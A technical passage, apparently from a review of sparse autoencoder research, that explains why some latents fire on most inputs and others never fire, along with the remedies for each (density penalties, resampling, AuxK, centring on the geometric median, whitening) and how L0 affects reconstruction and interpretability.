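| TopK | 0.43% | 43% |
| End-to-end | 1.10% | 29% |

The gradient-based SAE has the lowest median firing rate, which suggests that its latents are the most specific. It also has the fewest latents that fire on more than 1% of inputs, but the most that fire on more than 10%. A few dozen such dense latents hardly change the median.

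The figure for end-to-end training calls for some caution. At an L0 of 32, at most about 2,900 latents (32/0.011) can have a density of 1.10% or more. If these are half of the latents measured, no more than about 5,800 were measured. Olmo and colleagues used 15,360 latents in other comparisons and measured density on a sample, so either this SAE was smaller or the sample left out many rare latents.

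### Why training permits dense latents

TopK and JumpReLU SAEs tend to have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs do. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues explain why an L0 penalty does nothing to prevent such latents. A latent's density is the fraction of tokens it fires on. The densities add up to the average L0, so the penalty depends only on their mean. One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds as much to the penalty as 100 latents that each fire on 0.5%. The same argument applies to TopK, where k fixes the mean.

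A dense latent appears whenever it reduces reconstruction error enough to justify firing so often. With a penalty of λ per active latent, it lowers the total loss if it reduces the error by more than λ on average across the tokens where it fires. A latent for a direction in which activations vary strongly on every token easily meets this condition. Gated SAEs use an L1 penalty to decide which latents fire. This penalty is larger for larger values, which may explain why those SAEs have fewer dense latents.

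Dense latents, which fire on a large share of inputs, may be an artefact of how the SAE lowers its error. It uses a few latents for whatever varies most, and these are hard to interpret because they don't correspond to any specific concept. Alternatively, dense latents may reflect information that a language model has to represent on nearly every token, such as its position in the sentence. In that case, an accurate dictionary should contain dense latents.

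### Opposite pairs

Dense latents have an unusual geometry, which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) examines in detail. Many of them come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, the researchers gave latent i the score

sᵢ = max over j ≠ i of cos(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) · cos(Dᵢ, Dⱼ)

where Eᵢ and Dᵢ are the latent's encoder and decoder directions and cos is cosine similarity. If another latent is nearly opposite in both, each cosine is close to −1 and the score is close to 1. Two near-duplicates would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked the cosines and found none. Most latents with a density above 30% scored more than 0.9. The same tendency appeared in TopK and JumpReLU SAEs and on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

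Latents that fire on a large share of inputs can come in pairs that point in opposite directions, probably because latents cannot be negative. Suppose a network represents a quantity v along a direction u, and v is positive on half of the tokens and negative on the rest. A latent that points along u can represent only the positive values. A second latent pointing along −u covers the negative ones, and together they reconstruct vu on every token. Each latent fires on half of the tokens, and one of the two is active on each token.

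A single latent that could take either sign would replace two latents that represent opposites. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* proposes such latents to avoid wasting dictionary entries. In the example, this would free one entry but leave L0 unchanged, because the remaining latent would be active on every token. Its density would be 100%, even though the SAE would represent exactly the same thing as before. A latent's density therefore depends partly on whether the SAE allows negative values.

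### Retraining without the dense directions

Sun and colleagues also tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the activations. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations, and trained new SAEs on what was left. If training produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new SAEs should also have had them.

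New SAEs trained on activations with the subspace spanned by dense latents removed had almost no dense latents, which are latents that fire on a large share of inputs. When the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents was removed instead, the new SAEs still had many. The result was the same at both dictionary sizes, though it was reported in histograms without exact counts. Longer training did not remove dense latents. Their number stayed about the same after the first 100,000 or so steps.

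The experiment is good evidence that dense latents depend on particular directions in the activations, but it does not show that the language model uses those directions. The dense subspace probably contains much more of the activations' variance than the subspace removed for comparison. If an SAE uses dense latents merely to cover high-variance directions, removing those directions would also eliminate the latents. A stricter comparison would remove ordinary directions with the same total variance.

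*High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper, reports that SAEs trained from different random starts learned different dense latents that spanned the same subspace. Sparsity normally helps determine a latent's direction, because a wrong direction would require additional latents to correct it. But when several latents are active on most tokens anyway, different combinations of their directions can give a similar reconstruction at a similar L0. A convincing label for one dense latent may therefore describe a mixture that another training run would divide differently.

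### What dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues studied what dense latents represent in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents for every layer of Gemma 2 2B. They found six classes of dense latents and wrote an automatic test for each.

| Class | Test | Where the latents occur |
|---|---|---|
| Position | rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence | position in the text in all layers, the others mainly before layer 10 |
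| Context | steering changes the topic in the expected direction in more than 75% of cases where the topic changes | middle layers |
| Entropy | more than 0.2 of the encoder direction's length lies in the ten directions with the least effect on next-token scores | 40% of dense latents at layer 25 |
| Initial letter | at least 90 of the 100 tokens most promoted or most suppressed start with the same character | 20% of dense latents at layer 25 |
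| Part of speech | being a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts firing with an AUC above 0.75 | mainly early layers |
| Principal component | cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | usually one opposite pair per layer |

(AUC measures how well a yes-or-no prediction works, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

The position latents are the easiest to accept as real, because a token's position in its sentence or paragraph is always relevant. The paragraph latents did not respond to line breaks the researchers inserted mid-paragraph, so they seem to follow the structure of the text and not just its formatting.

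The entropy latents are harder to recognise because their directions have almost no direct effect on which token the model predicts, though they can still affect how confident the prediction is. Before the model computes its next-token scores, it rescales the activation vector to a standard length. Suppose the part of the vector that affects the scores has length 3 and the part that doesn't has length 4. The whole vector has length 5, so rescaling it to length 1 reduces the first part to 0.6. Without the second part, the first would have length 1, and all differences between the scores would be two-thirds larger. The prediction would then be more confident, with lower entropy.

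Sun and colleagues found one opposite pair at layer 25 that behaves this way. The pair's activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's predictions, and removing its direction lowered the entropy. The effect was much smaller when the researchers kept the rescaling factor at its original value. This is some of the best evidence that the model uses a dense direction. But other latents that passed the same test had almost no effect on entropy, so the 40% in the table is the share of latents with a certain geometry, whether or not their function is known.

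The latents for initial letters concern the next token, not the current one. One for the letter R has a density of 16%, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most start with R. Far fewer than 16% of English words start with R, so the latent must either suppress the letter or promote it in many places where the next token starts with a different one. The same layer also has narrower latents, such as one for tokens starting with "br", which has a density of 0.6%. In all, 114 latents passed this test, and 21 of them were dense. If those 21 are 20% of the dense latents, this layer has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary.

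### Latents whose meaning depends on the text

The context latents are the most surprising class, because they seem to stand for different things in different texts. They fire on long stretches of text, and the active latent in an opposite pair often changes when the topic does. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another.

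Sun and colleagues tested this by steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. They gave Gemma 2 2B a text of at least 400 tokens and collected the passages on which each latent of a pair had fired. The model then continued the text three times, once normally and once with each latent amplified. Another language model judged which latent's passages each continuation resembled. For several pairs, steering reliably moved the continuation towards the topic of the passages where the amplified latent had fired.

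The judge also compared the continuations with passages from other texts on which the same latents had fired. For the 11 best pairs, it answered "unclear" in 53% to 80% of these cases, compared with 2% to 5% for passages from the same text. This fits the idea that the latents work like pointers to the current topic. However, the comparison is not quite fair, because a continuation will usually resemble its own text more than an unrelated one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the latents might instead represent a general property that is hard to describe.

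Even if all six classes are valid, they cover less than half of the dense latents. Some of the tests are also lenient. For example, a correlation of 0.4 with position is enough to pass, though it leaves 84% of the variation in ranks unexplained. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining latents are noisy sums of sparse features, which would make them artefacts, but they have no method for telling these from meaningful latents. They studied the classes in only one language model, with one dictionary size and sparsity level per layer.

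Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports similar figures for a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts what later parts of a network will compute instead of reconstructing its input. Brian Chen and Josh Batson found plausible interpretations for six of its ten densest latents, including latents for content words, newlines, commas and places where a sentence could end. They had expected feature splitting to break up such general latents in a dictionary of 30 million. Because it did not, they suspected that all ten have some interpretable role. This is an informal note on ten latents, and the researchers judged the interpretations themselves.

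Anthropic found no pairs of latents with opposite output directions in its transcoder. The two latents with the most nearly opposite meanings, one for tokens unlikely to end a sentence and one for possible endings, had a cosine similarity of only −0.14. This is consistent with the findings on SAEs, because a transcoder's output directions describe effects on later layers, and two latents can respond to opposite values of one quantity without having opposite effects.

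### Penalising high density

If dense latents are undesirable, one can change the penalty so that they cost more. Smith and colleagues did this for JumpReLU SAEs by adding a term that grows with the square of each latent's density. In terms of the densities pᵢ, estimated on each training batch, the penalty has the form

λ Σᵢ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

The first term is the ordinary L0 penalty, and the constant p₀ is the density at which the two terms are equal. With p₀ = 0.1, the total penalty is 3% larger than the first term alone for a latent with a density of 0.3%, and six times as large for one with a density of 50%.

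Penalising only the squares of the densities would push all latents towards the same density. The sum of the squares equals n(m² + V), where n is the dictionary size, m is the mean density and V is the variance of the densities. At a fixed L0 and dictionary size, n and m are fixed, so the penalty would only reduce the variance. Smith and colleagues keep the linear term so that rare latents remain about as rare as they were.

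In SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated latents that fired on more than 10% of inputs and left the rest of the firing-frequency histogram almost unchanged. Reconstruction was slightly worse than with ordinary JumpReLU at the same L0 but still compared well with TopK and Gated SAEs.

The new penalty's effect on interpretability depends on how one averages the latents' scores. Smith and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then predict from the description how strongly the latent would fire on new text. They scored each latent by the rank correlation between its predicted and actual activations. A plain average over latents showed no clear benefit from the penalty. Smith and colleagues prefer to weight each latent by its density, which gives the expected score of an activation picked at random.

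The plain and weighted averages can differ greatly. In the earlier example of an SAE with an L0 of 32, 20 of the 12,288 latents account for 10 of the active latents on an average token. If those 20 score 0 and the others score 0.8, the plain average is still 0.80, but the weighted average is 0.55. Only the weighted average reflects that someone reading the active latents on an average token will find nearly a third of them useless.

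The new penalty usually did better than ordinary JumpReLU on the weighted average, although Gated SAEs had the best scores at low L0. The weighted score fell as L0 rose for nearly all the SAEs trained without the new penalty. With the new penalty, the score began to rise again beyond a certain L0, and Smith and colleagues cannot explain this rise.

The researchers are not sure that the change is an improvement, because training might split a dense latent into several that are just as hard to interpret. With p₀ = 0.1, replacing one latent with 50% density with five with 10% density each reduces the total penalty from 3λ to λ, even though L0 stays the same. A reader of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the separate post on this method, objected that dense latents might form the basis of a subspace that really is dense. Splitting them could then raise interpretability scores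 while making the dictionary less faithful to the network.

The retraining experiment makes this objection more serious. If the activations contain directions that vary on most tokens, a penalty on the SAE cannot remove them. The SAE has to represent them with more latents or leave them in the reconstruction error. If a dense latent tracks position or entropy, the penalty would therefore lose that signal or split it into arbitrary pieces. If the latent is a noisy sum of sparse features, the penalty could help by encouraging training to separate them. One could distinguish these cases by testing whether the latents that replace a dense one fire on recognisably different inputs. Smith and colleagues did not do this, nor did they try the SAEs on practical tasks.

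### Dense solutions at very high L0

Dense latents become harder to avoid as L0 rises. If k of a dictionary's n latents are active on each input, the average latent fires on a fraction k/n of inputs. With 3,072 latents, any k above 307 makes the average latent dense, meaning that it fires on more than 10% of inputs. A larger dictionary lowers this average, but a high k still allows an SAE to reconstruct its inputs without finding any structure in them.

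Opposite pairs show how. Take d perpendicular directions u₁ to u_d, and give the SAE two latents for each, one along uⱼ and one along −uⱼ. Any activation vector x is then exactly

x = b + Σⱼ [ReLU(uⱼ·(x − b)) uⱼ + ReLU(−uⱼ·(x − b)) (−uⱼ)]

In each pair, only the latent whose sign matches the input is active, so at most d latents fire on any input. For GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, this requires k = 768 and only 1,536 latents, each of which typically fires on about half of the tokens. The reconstruction error is zero whatever the directions are, even on random noise. Once k reaches d, the reconstruction loss therefore does not favor sparse latents over these dense ones.

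The problem begins before k reaches d. With k = 384, the same construction can reconstruct the 384 directions of greatest variance exactly, so the only error is in the directions in which activations vary least. Gao and colleagues report that SAEs do learn dense solutions as k approaches d.

A dense pair must reduce the error more to justify its place at low L0, because it takes up one of 32 places on every token when k is 32, but only one of 512 when k is 512. Many dense latents in an SAE whose L0 is close to d may reveal little about the network, whereas a pair that persists at a low L0 must reduce the error considerably. The pair aligned with the direction of greatest variance seems to be such a pair. Sun and colleagues found it at every L0 and dictionary size they examined for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, and raising L0 did not produce many more latents like it.

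## Why do some latents never fire?

Dead latents, the opposite extreme from dense ones, made up 22 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet, from 2024. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of the latents in an SAE with about 2 million died on GPT-2 Small when they did nothing to prevent it. Two remedies kept the share at 7% in their largest SAE, which still left more than a million of its 16 million latents dead.

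A latent that has stopped firing tends to stay silent because training can no longer change it. On one input, the gradients of the reconstruction error for the latent's two sets of weights are

decoder column: −2zᵢ(x − x̂)

encoder row: −2[(x − x̂)·Dᵢ](x − b) if latent i is active, and 0 otherwise

When a latent is inactive, zᵢ = 0 and the gradients for its encoder and decoder weights are both zero. A small change to those weights wouldn't affect the loss, so training doesn't adjust them, even if the latent's direction is exactly what the reconstruction lacks. This does no harm on a single token, where nearly every latent is inactive. But a latent that is inactive on every token stays inactive until something else changes, such as the offset b or the strength of the latents that compete with it.

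### How long a silence counts as death

If a latent fires on each token independently with probability p, the chance that it never fires in T tokens is about e^(−pT), which is below 5% when p is greater than 3/T.

By this rule, researchers' windows rule out very different densities. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (MacMillan and Ouellette, 2025) uses a window of 5 million activation vectors for SAEs trained on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind. Each vector belongs to one point on the globe. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) covers 19 models of language, images, proteins and genomes. It uses a window of 256,000 vectors during training and 100,000 for the final count.

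| Source | Window | Density that silence makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 10 million | above 0.00003% |
| MacMillan and Ouellette | 5 million | above 0.00006% |
| Simon and colleagues, during training | 256,000 | above 0.0012% |
| Simon and colleagues, final count | 100,000 | above 0.003% |

These limits are too optimistic for topic-specific latents. A latent for Icelandic might fire hundreds of times in one document and then not fire again for millions of tokens.

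The right window also depends on dictionary size. Simon and colleagues found that their death rates stopped falling once the window reached about 100,000 vectors. But their standard SAE has 8,192 latents with 64 active, so an average latent fires once in 128 vectors. In a dictionary of 16 million latents with 32 active per token, an average latent would fire once in 500,000 tokens and have an 82% chance of looking dead after 100,000 tokens.

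The window used to flag dead latents also affects training if a remedy acts on the flagged latents. Gao and colleagues point out that their window sets the minimum density of a latent at roughly one in 10 million tokens, because a latent that fires less often counts as dead and their remedy starts to retrain it.

### Restarting and retraining dead latents

Bricken and colleagues used resampling, which gives dead latents new weights at intervals during training. The procedure finds latents that have not been firing and inputs that the SAE reconstructs badly, then points the latents' new weights towards those inputs. When a similar input comes up again, a resampled latent has a high pre-activation, so it fires and receives a gradient.

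Resampling dead latents can work well. Gao and colleagues resampled four times while training ReLU and Gated SAEs for comparison, and these generally had as few dead latents as their TopK SAEs, or fewer. But the choice of new weights may matter. In his *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper*, Nanda drew new random weights, and he suspects this may have produced his large cluster of rarely firing latents. In the SAE he was replicating, only 4% of latents were dead and 7% fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

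Nanda's rare latents also had nearly the same encoder direction. One explanation comes from a later note in Anthropic's online research series, the Transformer Circuits Thread. Subtracting b from the input leaves a constant nonzero value on neurons that are usually almost inactive. Encoder weights with the opposite sign turn this constant into an extra negative offset. When a training step reduces a latent's activation, it lowers the real offset and also strengthens these weights. Latents under this pressure therefore all drift in the same direction and become less likely to fire.

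With resampling, a dead latent learns nothing until it is next resampled. Ghost gradients, which Jermyn and Templeton introduced at Anthropic in 2024, give it a continuous training signal. The method builds a second reconstruction from the dead latents and uses its error to train them. Each dead latent's activation of zero is replaced with a value that depends on exp(hᵢ), which is positive even when the pre-activation hᵢ is negative. But the signal is very weak when hᵢ is far below zero. At hᵢ = −1, exp(hᵢ) is 0.37, but at hᵢ = −10 it is only 0.00005.

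Gao and colleagues instead use two other methods. One is to start each latent's encoder row in the same direction as its decoder column, though training can then move them apart. This probably helps because each latent then fires on inputs that its own direction can help reconstruct. If the two directions were random and unrelated, the latent would mostly add noise to the reconstruction, and training could reduce the error fastest by reducing the latent's activation.

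The other measure is the AuxK loss, which works as follows. First, the SAE makes its usual reconstruction x̂, which leaves an error e = x − x̂. Next, it takes the dead latents with the largest pre-activations on this input, typically 512 of them, and uses their decoder directions to build an estimate ê of that error. The training loss then becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖e − ê‖²

with α typically 1/32. The second term gives those dead latents a gradient towards whatever the active ones missed. Once such a latent is strong enough to enter the top k, it takes part in the ordinary reconstruction again. The extra term adds about 10% to the cost of training.

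In the SAE with 2 million latents, either measure made the number of dead latents fall during training, after an early spike. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues found AuxK equally important in a far smaller dictionary. Of the 1,024 latents in their neutrino SAE, 286 were dead at the end of training without AuxK and none with it. Every nonzero AuxK weight they tried, from 1/256 to 1/4, left no dead latents and barely changed reconstruction.

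Another note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, from January 2025, reports that a small penalty on latents that do not fire was extremely helpful. This penalty acts on almost every token, so its coefficient is only 0.000003, compared with about 10 for the sparsity penalty. The same recipe uses a sample of the data to set each latent's starting offset so that each of the m latents fires on a fraction 10,000/m of inputs. Training therefore begins with an L0 of about 10,000 and no dead latents, and the sparsity penalty then lowers L0.

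### Dead before the first training step

The same TopK SAE, trained with the same remedies, has almost no dead latents on GPT-2, but 72% of its latents are dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranges from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Simon and colleagues trace these differences to outliers, entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant across all inputs.

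Suppose one entry of the input vector is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero by about 1. At the start of training, the bias b is zero and the encoder's weights are random. A latent with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets +10 from it on every input, and a latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10. The other entries together typically add or subtract only about 1, so the first latent fires on every input and the second never fires.

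In general, if μ is the average activation vector, the pre-activation at the start of training has a fixed part and a varying part:

hᵢ = Eᵢ·μ + Eᵢ·(x − μ)

Simon and colleagues measure which part dominates with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each entry. When γ is high, a latent can be dead in two ways. In death by ReLU, the fixed part is so negative that no input lifts the pre-activation above zero. In death by TopK, the pre-activation can be positive, but other latents with larger fixed parts take all k places on every input.

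The share of latents that start out dead follows from γ in a few steps. The dot product of a random direction of length 1 with a fixed vector of length L is roughly normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation L/√d. Across latents, the fixed parts therefore have a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, while the varying part on a typical input has one of ‖σ‖/√d. Over N inputs, the largest varying part reaches about C of its standard deviations, where C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A latent is dead by ReLU if its fixed part is below −C‖σ‖/√d, which happens with probability

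P(dead by ReLU) = Φ(−C/γ)

The dimension d cancels, so one formula serves models of any width. For TopK, a latent has to clear a higher bar than zero. When γ is high, nearly the same k latents win on every input, so the bar is the fixed part that only k of the n latents exceed. This is t_k standard deviations above zero, where t_k = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n), and the same reasoning gives

P(dead by TopK) ≈ Φ(t_k − C/γ)

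This probability covers every latent that is never selected, including those that ReLU would set to zero anyway. The approximation is accurate when γ is above about 3.

If n = 8,192 and γ = 5, and we test the SAE on 100,000 inputs, then C = 4.26 and C/γ = 0.85. With k = 64, t_k is 2.42, and the share of dead latents is Φ(1.57), or 94%. With k = 16, t_k rises to 2.89 and the share to 98%. With k = 256, t_k falls to 1.86 and the share to 84%. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of γ.

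| γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK, k = 256 | k = 64 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 67% | 84% | 93% |
| 5 | 20% | 84% | 94% | 98% |
| 15 | 39% | 94% | 98% | 99.5% |

At γ = 5, about 170 latents are alive with k = 16, 480 with k = 64 and 1,280 with k = 256. Doubling the dictionary to 16,384 latents at k = 64 adds only about 100 live latents. The size of the test sample also matters little. Increasing it from 1,000 inputs to a million raises C only from 3.09 to 4.75, which lowers the share of dead latents from 96% to 93% at γ = 5 and k = 64.

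To test the formulas, Simon and colleagues measured latent death in untrained SAEs across 454 model-layer combinations. The rank correlation with γ was 0.82 for death by ReLU and 0.89 for death by TopK. For AlphaFold3, which has a γ of about 15, 98% of latents are dead at the start, as the table predicts. The formula overestimates death by ReLU in some layers of ESM3, where a few inputs deviate from the average by 8 or 9 standard deviations and activate latents that the formula counts as dead.

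Before measuring γ, one has to rescale every activation vector to the same length. Otherwise, differences in length between tokens inflate σ, even though they don't affect which latents fire. On the image model DINOv3-7B, skipping this step made the correlation between γ and latent death negative (−0.61).

These percentages describe random weights at the start of training. They don't give the number of dead latents at the end, because many latents recover. For every language model that Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on, some SAEs ended up with no dead latents. But those models were all small, so the study doesn't show how often large language models have a high γ.

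### Why AuxK fails when outliers are severe

Simon and colleagues tracked the recovery in synthetic data, where they could set γ. At low γ, recovery took a few hundred thousand training steps. At γ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of the latents were still dead after 2 million steps, or about 8 billion inputs.

Latents that are dead because TopK doesn't select them recover fairly quickly. The living latents' activations start out large because these latents have to reproduce the average vector μ. Once they have learned to reproduce it, their activations shrink and other latents can enter the top k. At γ = 20, recovery took about 200,000 steps, and it happened even with b fixed.

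Latents that are dead by ReLU depend on b to recover, because moving b towards μ removes the fixed part of their pre-activations. When b was held fixed, they never recovered. But b learns slowly. The gradient for an encoder weight includes the size of the input, unlike the gradient for b, so living latents can adapt to a large μ with small changes to their weights. Once they reproduce μ, little error remains to move b further. After 2 million steps, b had covered about 90% of the distance to μ at γ = 20, but only 50% to 70% at γ of 30 or more.

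AuxK does not speed this up, because it applies a ReLU to the dead latents before using them, so those with negative pre-activations still get no gradient. It does help by preventing new deaths. When the living latents shrink, some fall below zero and become dead by ReLU, and AuxK prevents many of these deaths by training latents that are just short of the top k. At a γ of 10 to 20, this can decide whether the SAE recovers. At 30 or more, most of the latents below zero have been there since the start, and AuxK cannot train them.

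The absolute size of μ also matters because it determines how far b has to move. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15 and start with about 98% of their latents dead, but ‖μ‖ is about 80,000 for AlphaFold3 and 500 for ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of latents were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

### Centring the activations

This account suggests starting b at the centre of the activations, so that training does not have to move it there. This mean-centring removes the fixed part of every pre-activation without adding computation at run time. In untrained SAEs, centring cut the share of dead latents from 83% to almost zero on ESM3 and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. On layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead at the end of training without any remedy and 25% with AuxK, but almost none with centring.

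Simon and colleagues recommend centring activations on their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the activation vectors. A few tokens with very large vectors can pull the mean far from the typical token. In one layer of the image model DINOv3-B, 58% of latents started out dead without centring, 92% with the mean and none with the geometric median.

The revived latents were useful. Simon and colleagues counted how many of 187 concepts from SwissProt, a database of annotated proteins, had at least one latent on layer 24 of ESM3 that identified them with an F1 score above 0.7. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. All the SAEs had k = 16.

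| Dictionary size | Concepts without centring | Concepts with centring |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 61 | 100 |
| 4,096 | 69 | 121 |
| 8,192 | 73 | 127 |

The centred SAE with 2,048 latents captures 100 concepts, compared with 73 for the uncentred one with 8,192. ESM3 is among the models with the most dead latents, so the gain from centring should be much smaller where γ is low.

Bricken and colleagues already initialised b this way, as did Gao and colleagues, although Simon and colleagues note that other work has left out centring. Outliers therefore cannot explain the 90% of latents that died in the SAE on GPT-2 Small. With centred inputs and random weights, each of its 2 million latents should be among the 32 active latents roughly 150 times in 10 million tokens, so most of the deaths must have happened during training. The same is probably true of the neutrino SAE, since Bonnet-Guerrini and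 colleagues centred their activations and still had 286 dead latents without AuxK.

### When activations vary in only a few directions

Centring also failed on Evo1, a model of genomes. It lowered the share of latents that were dead at the start of training from 96% to 73%, and about 58% were still dead after training. Evo1's activation vectors have 4,096 entries, but four directions account for 99% of their variance. Latents that happen to align with these directions have pre-activations that vary widely, so theirs are the k largest on every input. The other latents' pre-activations vary too little to reach the top k. Simon and colleagues found a milder form of this in the first layers of four other models, where 21% to 26% of latents started out dead despite centring.

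Whitening solves the problem by rotating and rescaling the activations until every direction has the same variance. It left no dead latents at the start on any model in the study. However, it also changes the SAE's training objective, because errors in directions that barely varied before now count as much as errors in directions that varied a lot. This could help if the small variations carry meaning, or waste latents if they are noise.

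Active Subspace Initialization, an alternative, starts the latents' weights in the directions where the data varies most, without changing the data itself. On Evo1, it worked only when it confined all the latents to one or two dimensions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank of the centred activations is below about 2% of d. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of each direction's share of the variance. It equals 2 if two directions share all the variance equally, and d if all d directions do.

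### How L0 affects death in trained SAEs

The formula implies that a lower k leaves more latents dead at the start, and the weather-model SAEs suggest that it also slows their recovery. MacMillan and Ouellette trained TopK SAEs with k between 16 and 256 and dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 latents, all with AuxK. Dead latents took longer to recover at lower k, especially in the wider dictionaries, and some of the SAEs with the lowest k were never free of dead latents.

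Low average density cannot explain why some latents never fire. Even with 16,384 latents and k = 16, an average latent would fire almost 4,900 times in the 5 million vectors that MacMillan and Ouellette wait before calling a latent dead. A low k may slow the recovery of dead latents because a latent needs a higher activation to rank in the top 16 than in the top 256.

At low k, widening the dictionary did not measurably change the reconstruction error, possibly because so many of the added latents were dead. These results come from one layer of one model. MacMillan and Ouellette used each vector only once, and longer training might have revived more latents.

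Other SAEs show the same tendency. *SynthSAEBench* attributes the poor results of Matryoshka SAEs at low L0 to dead latents. Sparsity penalties can also kill latents that start out alive. Simon and colleagues trained a centred ReLU SAE on an image generator. No latents were dead from outliers at the start, but about 80% died under the strongest L1 penalty they tried.

An SAE can also have no dead latents because it is not sparse. On AlphaFold3 and Evo1, centred JumpReLU SAEs had no dead latents, but their L0 was above 640, ten times the target of 64. A low death rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the SAE's L0.

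The optimiser, usually Adam, can also make latents stop firing at any L0. Adam divides each training step by a running average of the size of recent gradients. If a latent hasn't fired for a long time, this average is close to zero. When the latent next fires, its first step can be unusually large, about three times the normal size with Adam's usual settings, and this can stop it from firing again. Simon and colleagues cite earlier work in which SparseAdam, a version that updates its averages only for latents with a nonzero gradient, substantially reduced the number of latents lost this way.

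### Wasted, surplus or merely rare?

Deleting a dead latent changes neither L0 nor the reconstruction on text where it doesn't fire, so its capacity is wasted. Only about 12 million of the latents in Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE were working, but it took up almost three times as much memory as an SAE with 12 million latents.

Many dead latents could also mean that the dictionary is too large for the features available. One test is to revive the latents and check whether they learn anything. In an SAE with 8,192 latents trained on ESM3, reviving latents by centring added 54 protein concepts, so the uncentred SAE had not run out of concepts to learn. The evidence for large language models is less direct. Gao and colleagues kept 93% of 16 million latents alive on GPT-4, so a huge dictionary need not be mostly dead, but AuxK trains latents to reduce any error, including noise.

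A latent can also fire without being useful. Rescaling all of ESM3's activation vectors to the same length lowered the share of dead latents from about 75% to 20%, but the resulting SAE captured fewer protein concepts than the one trained without any remedy for dead latents. Nanda's ultra-rare latents fired occasionally, but those he looked at were not interpretable. The number of dead latents is a poor measure of an SAE's quality, although a high number is a good reason to check how the SAE was trained.

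Some silent latents may represent something real that the sample lacks. A latent for Icelandic will look dead on any amount of English text. If many of the silent latents fire when the model is run on ten times as much varied text, those latents are just rarely active. A latent whose pre-activation often comes close to its cutoff may also need only the right input, whereas one whose pre-activation stays far below zero on every kind of text is probably dead.

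## Do more active latents make an SAE more useful?

It depends on the use. At a fixed dictionary size, raising L0 improves reconstruction and usually improves classifiers trained on the latents. It also makes individual latents harder to describe and has no predictable effect on steering. Most of the evidence comes from GPT-2 Small and Google's Gemma 2 models, and some measures are much less reliable than others.

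### Reconstruction and next-token loss

A higher L0 nearly always lowers reconstruction error, but researchers also want to know whether the language model can still work with the result. They often convert the next-token loss with the SAE's output in place into a score called loss recovered:

(H₀ − H*) / (H₀ − H)

H is the model's original loss, H* is its loss when the SAE's output replaces the activation, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace it. An SAE that reconstructs the activation perfectly scores 1.

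In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured loss recovered and seven other aspects of quality. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven kinds on one middle layer in each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Reconstruction improved as L0 rose. The kinds of SAE differed clearly in performance below an L0 of 100, but most performed about equally well between 100 and 500.

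Loss recovered makes SAEs look better than they are because its baseline is a language model with its activations replaced by zeros, which predicts terribly. If the original loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, an SAE that scores 98% still adds 0.2 to the loss. Gao and colleagues report a score of 98.2% for their SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. With that SAE's output in place of the original activations, GPT-4 predicted only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. An improvement from 97% to 98% at a higher L0 can therefore matter more than it seems.

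### The first grid of measures, on GPT-2

Gao and colleagues were the first to vary dictionary size and L0 together and score the latents in several ways. They trained TopK SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, with k up to 512.

Their probe score, based on the best single latent for each of 61 classification tasks, improved as k rose, then got worse, and was poor at k = 512.

By contrast, latents were easiest to explain in SAEs with more latents in total and fewer active ones. Gao and colleagues measured this with Neuron to Graph, an automatic method that describes a latent as a set of short token patterns. It takes up to 16 texts on which the latent fires, cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates the latent, and replaces tokens that make no difference with wildcards. A good set of patterns has high precision (the latent fires where the patterns predict) and high recall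 (the patterns predict most of the latent's activations).

A likely reason is that raising k lets smaller pre-activations through, and a latent's weak activations tend to be less specific than its strong ones, as with the Arabic latent that fired faintly on mostly non-Arabic text. The patterns are also very simple, so a latent for something like sarcasm would score badly at any k. The scores at 2,048 latents and k = 512 are misleading because the average latent there fires on a quarter of all tokens, so even a crude pattern predicts it well.

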